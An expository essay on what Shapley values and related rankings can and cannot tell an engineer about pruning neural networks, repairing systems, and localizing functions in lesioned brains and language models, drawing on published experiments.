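The two pumps and the pipe have Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Someone who prunes the lowest-ranked components first can remove pump A without affecting the flow, but then removing pump B stops it. The pumps' Shapley values add up to 1/3, but the loss from removing both is 1, because this removes every dividend whose set contains A or B, for a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The pumps' Shapley values include only part of those dividends, and the pipe's includes the rest.

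The shares are no better as a guide to repair. If both pumps have failed and the pipe is intact, restoring either pump gains 1, which is six times its share, and restoring the other afterwards gains nothing. If everything has failed, no single repair helps, so the mechanic has to compare pairs. The shares are sufficient for localization, because all three parts help to move the water and none has a share of zero.

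### Why a ranking can fail

If only one component has to go, its single-lesion effect is the cost, and no other rule can improve on it. The Shapley value can choose the wrong component. Suppose P and Q are duplicates and R does something different:

| Intact components | Score |
|---|---|
| P, Q or both | 6 |
| R alone | 1 |
| R with P, Q or both | 10 |

The Shapley values are 3.5 for P, 3.5 for Q and 3 for R. Removing R, which has the lowest share, lowers the score from 10 to 6, but removing either P or Q alone leaves it at 10. P and Q are therefore the worst pair to keep, even though they have the highest shares. The Banzhaf index has the same flaw, with values of 3.75, 3.75 and 3.25, because it also credits each duplicate for states in which the other is missing.

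*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy examples to question whether the axioms are suitable for choosing a model's inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant variables. Something similar can happen with components. If a system performs as well as its best intact part, and its three parts score 3, 7 and 10 alone, their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The two weaker parts get 40 percent of the credit, although removing both would not change the system's performance.

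*Feature Importance* (2023) asks why axioms for importance should refer to every possible submodel. I think this objection is right for pruning. Someone who plans to keep 90 percent of a network doesn't need to know how it behaves with 10 percent left, yet the Shapley value gives both levels of damage the same weight.

A share of exactly zero does justify removal if restoring a component never lowers performance. Each marginal contribution is then zero or more, so an average of zero means the component is null, and an engineer can remove all the null components together without lowering performance. A small positive share does not guarantee that removal is harmless, as the pump example shows.

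### Pruning real networks

Early evidence for Shapley rankings came mainly from removing the top-ranked components. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 highest-ranked filters from Inception-v3, its accuracy fell from 74 to 38 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent, while removing 20 at random made no difference. It took about 30 filters to reduce accuracy to chance, and twice as many when they chose filters by conductance.

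Those results show that the ranking finds critical filters, but pruning depends on whether the lowest-ranked filters can be removed safely. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training. When they removed the lowest-ranked filters first, the classifier withstood the loss of almost half its filters. Dropout makes networks more tolerant of missing filters in general, so the ranking may explain only part of this result.

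Dixit and colleagues tested both ends of the ranking on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to two of them. They calculated Shapley values for all 256 experts on addition, subtraction and multiplication, using 1,000 random orders. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor. They then removed experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The intact model solved about 65 percent of them.

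| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked one | Slight rise |
| Lowest five | 4% drop, on average |
| Lowest 70 | 14% drop |
| One high-ranked expert | About the same drop as the lowest 70 |
| Highest 40 | Falls to zero |

The scores came from plain arithmetic questions and still predicted which experts mattered for word problems, which is a harder test than scoring and testing on the same questions. But the experiment didn't try removing experts at random or by a ranking that takes less computing, so it doesn't show that the Shapley values were worth nine days of computing.

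Another of their results comes closer to the check needed for the pumps. In one early layer, removing one expert lowered average accuracy by 16 percent from 87.8 percent. Removing the other seven experts in that layer together caused no significant drop. Unlike the two pumps, these seven can all be removed at once.

How many components a network can spare also depends on its training. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits. When training included a penalty on large weights, removing the 160 lowest-ranked neurons did not reduce accuracy, but removing the top 40 reduced it to chance. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50 percent, because the work was spread over more neurons.

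In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared approximate Shapley values with simpler scores for choosing which whole layers to remove from language models. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In one example, removing layer 27 alone did the least harm, with a perplexity of 14.98, followed by layer 10 (14.99) and layer 11 (15.02). But the best pair to remove was layers 10 and 11, which gave 15.43, compared with 15.45 for layers 27 and 10. Removing layer 27 first and then measuring the remaining layers again also missed the best pair, because it selected layer 10 next.

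No ranking can identify both the best single layer to remove and the best pair, because the best single layer, layer 27, is not in the best pair. The loss here is only 0.03 points, but the problem applies to every rule that gives one number per component, whatever its axioms.

To estimate the Shapley values, Ding and colleagues removed random sets of layers and trained a small network to predict the resulting performance. They used its predictions to calculate each layer's average marginal contribution, then deleted the layers that contributed least. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text after pruning. ShortGPT scores each layer once, while SLEB removes layers step by step.

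| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Approximate Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The step-by-step method does slightly better for light pruning. The Shapley method does better as more layers are removed, which makes sense because its average includes cases where many layers are missing. SLEB already achieves most of the improvement over ShortGPT, though the methods also differ in how they score a layer.

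The Shapley method isn't always better. With 12 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, the model pruned by the Shapley method had a perplexity of 305 on Wikipedia text, worse than the 127 for SLEB, although it did better on two other collections of text. The methods also differed much less in accuracy on test questions than in perplexity. With 12 layers removed from LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy was 39.5 percent for the Shapley method, 39.1 for ShortGPT and 38.1 for SLEB, compared with 61.9 for the intact model.

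Ding and colleagues sampled sets of remaining layers only at chosen sizes. If those sizes don't cover the full range evenly, their score is a semivalue other than the Shapley value, and it gives more weight to particular levels of damage. That could help with pruning, where the engineer knows roughly how many layers will remain.

Evidence on attention heads is more mixed. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks the 144 heads of GPT-2 by an approximate Shapley value based on pairs. Removing the lowest-ranked heads generally did less harm than removing heads at random, but random removal sometimes did better when at most 12 percent of the heads were removed. The paper attributes this to random pruning sometimes keeping low-importance heads, but if keeping those heads helped, the ranking had underrated them.

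*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the single-lesion effect of each head. Removing a head occasionally causes a huge error on a few examples, so the method uses the damaged model's median performance across examples. The median of a sum generally isn't the sum of the medians, so this score doesn't satisfy additivity. Deleting heads doesn't require additivity, because nobody has to combine their scores into a total.

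Shares suit pruning better when an engineer removes some weights from every layer instead of deleting whole layers, because the task resembles dividing a budget. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores layers by approximate Shapley values so that the amount pruned can vary by layer. The values don't show how performance changes as a layer loses more weights, so the engineer has to test the pruned network.

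Methods that select a set of components have their own versions of some Shapley axioms. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), if an optimal set contains one of two interchangeable players, swapping in the other gives another optimal set. For any null player, some optimal set also leaves it out. Efficiency and additivity seem to have no counterpart, and the remaining conditions don't single out one method. This hardly matters for pruning, because one experiment can measure how much performance drops when a proposed set is removed. An engineer can propose several sets using any score that is quick to compute, test removing each set as a whole, and keep the best result.

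### Repairing parts and breaking them

A mechanic who can see which parts have failed can compare the gains from the possible repairs without averaging over other states of damage. If the mechanic has to decide before seeing the damage, they have to average each repair's gain over the states likely to occur.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip define separate measures for a defender and a saboteur. For a set of parts X, the defender's measure is the probability that repairing every failed part in X would get a failed system working. The saboteur's measure is the probability that breaking every working part in X would stop a working system. When parts fail independently, both measures for a single part can be calculated from its slope, the probability that its condition decides whether the system works. The defender's measure is the slope times the probability that the part has failed, and the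 saboteur's is the slope times the probability that the part is working.

Suppose each pump is down 20 percent of the time and the pipe 1 percent.

| Part | Slope | Defender's measure | Saboteur's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pump | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.158 |
| Pipe | 0.960 | 0.010 | 0.950 |

The defender should start with a pump and the saboteur should attack the pipe, so no single ranking can serve both. The Shapley value ranks the pipe first, which would mislead the defender.

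The measures also apply to groups. Making both pumps fail-proof gains the defender 0.040, the same as making one fail-proof, because one reliable pump is enough. Breaking both pumps gains the saboteur 0.950, which is as much as breaking the pipe and three times the sum of the gains from breaking each pump alone.

A crew that repairs parts as they fail may also want to know which part causes the most stoppages. The earlier match between Shapley values and the chance of stopping the system assumed that nobody repairs the parts. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip show that repairs can break it. Their example has three parts and fails whenever part 3 is down together with part 1 or part 2. All three parts run for the same average time before failing and take the same average time to repair. If p is the fraction of time that a part is down, the parts cause these proportions of the system's failures:

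- part 1: (1 − p)/(4 − 3p)
- part 2: (1 − p)/(4 − 3p)
- part 3: (2 − p)/(4 − 3p)

When parts are rarely down, the proportions are close to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. When they are nearly always down, part 3 causes almost every failure. The proportions match the Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 only when each part is down two thirds of the time (p = 2/3).

The pumps and the pipe all fail equally often, so the number of stoppages each part causes is proportional to its slope. The slopes are p(1 − p) for each pump and (1 + p)(1 − p) for the pipe, so each pump causes p/(1 + 3p) of the stoppages and the pipe causes (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). These proportions match the Shapley values only at p = 1/3. If each part is down 1 percent of the time (p = 0.01), the pipe causes about 98 percent of the stoppages, and a crew that relied on the pipe's Shapley share of 2/3 would spend too much on the pumps.

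### Repair by deletion

In machine learning, repair can also mean deleting harmful components. Ghorbani and Zou tested their face classifier on a set of photographs balanced by sex and race, and it classified only 54.7 percent of black women correctly. They used accuracy on this set as the value function and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9 percent, and accuracy on the whole set rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Deleting 105 filters chosen by conductance raised accuracy on the whole set only to 88.7 percent. Ghorbani and Zou used the same photographs to choose the filters and to measure the improvement, so the improvement on other photographs could be smaller.

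Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters in Inception-v3 that made it vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a chosen error. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74 to 67 percent. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

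The deletions are the evidence for these repairs, since a negative Shapley value doesn't guarantee that removing a component will help. In the simplified Space Invaders circuit, the harmful input has a Shapley value of −1/2, but the loop already cancels its effect, so removing the input from the intact network doesn't help.

### Finding where a function is

If restoring a component never lowers performance, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the largest marginal contribution all give the same list of components, those that aren't null. Errors in the list therefore come from the data or from predictions about missing rows.

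Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested this kind of localization with real brain damage and invented abilities. They took the lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and chose one or two areas to control each invented ability. They calculated each patient's score from the damage to those areas, then checked whether four methods could identify the chosen areas.

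The table gives the percentage of areas that three of the methods each classified correctly. Lesion-symptom mapping compares patients who have damage in an area with patients who don't. The prediction method measures how much worse a computer model predicts the scores without information about an area.

| Imaginary ability | Lesion-symptom mapping | Prediction method | Shapley method |
|---|---|---|---|
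| One area, intact or damaged | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, both needed | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, either enough | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, graded, multiplied | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Two areas, graded, averaged | 33 | 52 | 64 |

Lesion-symptom mapping does badly because strokes often damage several areas at once, so areas with no role in the ability appear to matter. Correcting for lesion size raised its accuracy for a single area from 48 to 71 percent. The other two methods analyze all the areas jointly and performed about equally well, so the test supports using combinations of lesions but gives little support to the Shapley weights in particular.

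With graded damage, the Shapley method always found the two true areas, but it also gave some credit to 38 to 48 percent of the other areas. These false contributions were mostly small and made up 18 or 19 percent of the total credit, compared with 87 percent for lesion-symptom mapping. The averaged case is additive, although Zavaglia and colleagues describe it as redundant. Each area contributes the same amount whatever the state of the other, so exact Shapley values would give every irrelevant area zero. The errors must come from the regression trees that predicted the missing combinations, not from the Shapley rule.

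Clinical studies depend on the same kind of prediction. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) used data from 272 patients to look for the regions behind weakness in the left arm and leg, among 150 regions and nerve tracts. They repeatedly calculated Shapley values and moved the regions with the smallest contributions into a combined "rest of the brain", until they had the smallest set for which the rest made no significant contribution. The strongest contributions came from three pathways on the right side: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract, and the tract that links the cortex to the cerebellum through the pons.

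Scoring the discarded regions together is a sensible precaution, because two regions that back each other up might each look unimportant alone. But the check is probably weak, because damage to two small regions barely changes the overall condition of such a large group. The predictor was right for 95 percent of patients. Toba and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 80 percent, but predicting "no weakness" for everyone would have been right 89 percent of the time, because only 30 of the 272 patients had the weakness.

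The result also shows a limit of lesion evidence. Damage to the corticospinal tract can cause weakness even if the regions that plan the movement are intact, because the tract carries commands to the spinal cord. Lesion studies can show which parts a function needs, but researchers have to record activity or trace connections to learn what each part does.

A localization claim also requires comparing a component's role across functions, since a component that every task needs is not specific to any one of them. Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters specific to single image categories, such as zebras and carousels. They excluded the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the others by their contribution to recognizing one category. After they removed the top 20 carousel filters, the network recognized only 8 percent of carousels, compared with 40 percent when they chose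 the filters by conductance.

Removing the filters for a single category left overall accuracy intact, which suggests that those filters are specific. But overall accuracy covers 1,000 categories, so completely losing one changes it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the zebra filters could have ruined horse recognition without visibly changing the average. Testing the most similar categories separately would be more informative.

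### Localization and editing

Researchers often locate a behavior to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps in editing it, using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts by causal tracing, which involved scrambling the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in" so that the model lost the answer, then restoring the original activity of five neighboring layers. The more of the answer's probability returned, the more information about the fact those layers presumably held. In effect, causal tracing measures the marginal contribution of a group of layers when their activity is restored in one damaged state.

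They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. For 652 facts, they compared how well the edit worked at each layer with that layer's tracing result. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits in this model, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

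Average edit success was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so the tracing results had little variation to explain within most layers. But this near-uniform success also supports the conclusion of Hase and colleagues, because it means that an editor doesn't need to work where tracing locates the fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks. One of them, Fact Forcing, closely resembles causal tracing, because the editor has to make the model give the true answer even though the subject is scrambled. Tracing results predicted success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. Localization therefore helps more when the experiment that locates a function resembles the planned change. Shapley values for the layers wouldn't solve the problem, because they measure the effect of disabling layers,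 not rewriting them.

Li and Subramani cite this result in 2026 and add a possible reason for caution about edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they studied, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, the kind of component that ROME changes. Editing a block that many tasks share could affect behaviors the editor did not intend to change. Li and Subramani made no edits to test this prediction.

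They also examined components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing these usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, because removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. Some functions may therefore be much easier to localize than others, and comparing the damage across tasks is a way to find out which.

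The table below matches each practical question with a suitable rule and the axioms that the rule needs.

| Question | Suitable rule | Axioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which single component can go at least cost? | Single-lesion effect | None, since the effect is the cost |
| Which set can go at least cost? | Measured loss for each candidate set, with any cheap score to propose candidates | None |
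| What does a repair gain when the damage is known? | Marginal contribution to the components now working | None |
| Which part should a defender protect or a saboteur attack? | Slope times the chance that the part is down (defender) or up (saboteur), if failures are independent | Additivity and the null-component axiom |
| Which part's failure will stop the system, if parts wear out alike and nobody repairs them? | Shapley value | All four, which follow from the way the parts fail |
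| Which part causes the most stoppages when a crew makes repairs? | Slope times how often the part fails, if failures and repairs are independent | Additivity and the null-component axiom; efficiency only for percentages |
| Which components does a function need in at least some states of damage? | Any test that detects a nonzero marginal contribution | The null-component axiom |
| Where can someone edit a behavior? | Trial edits, with tests for side effects | None |
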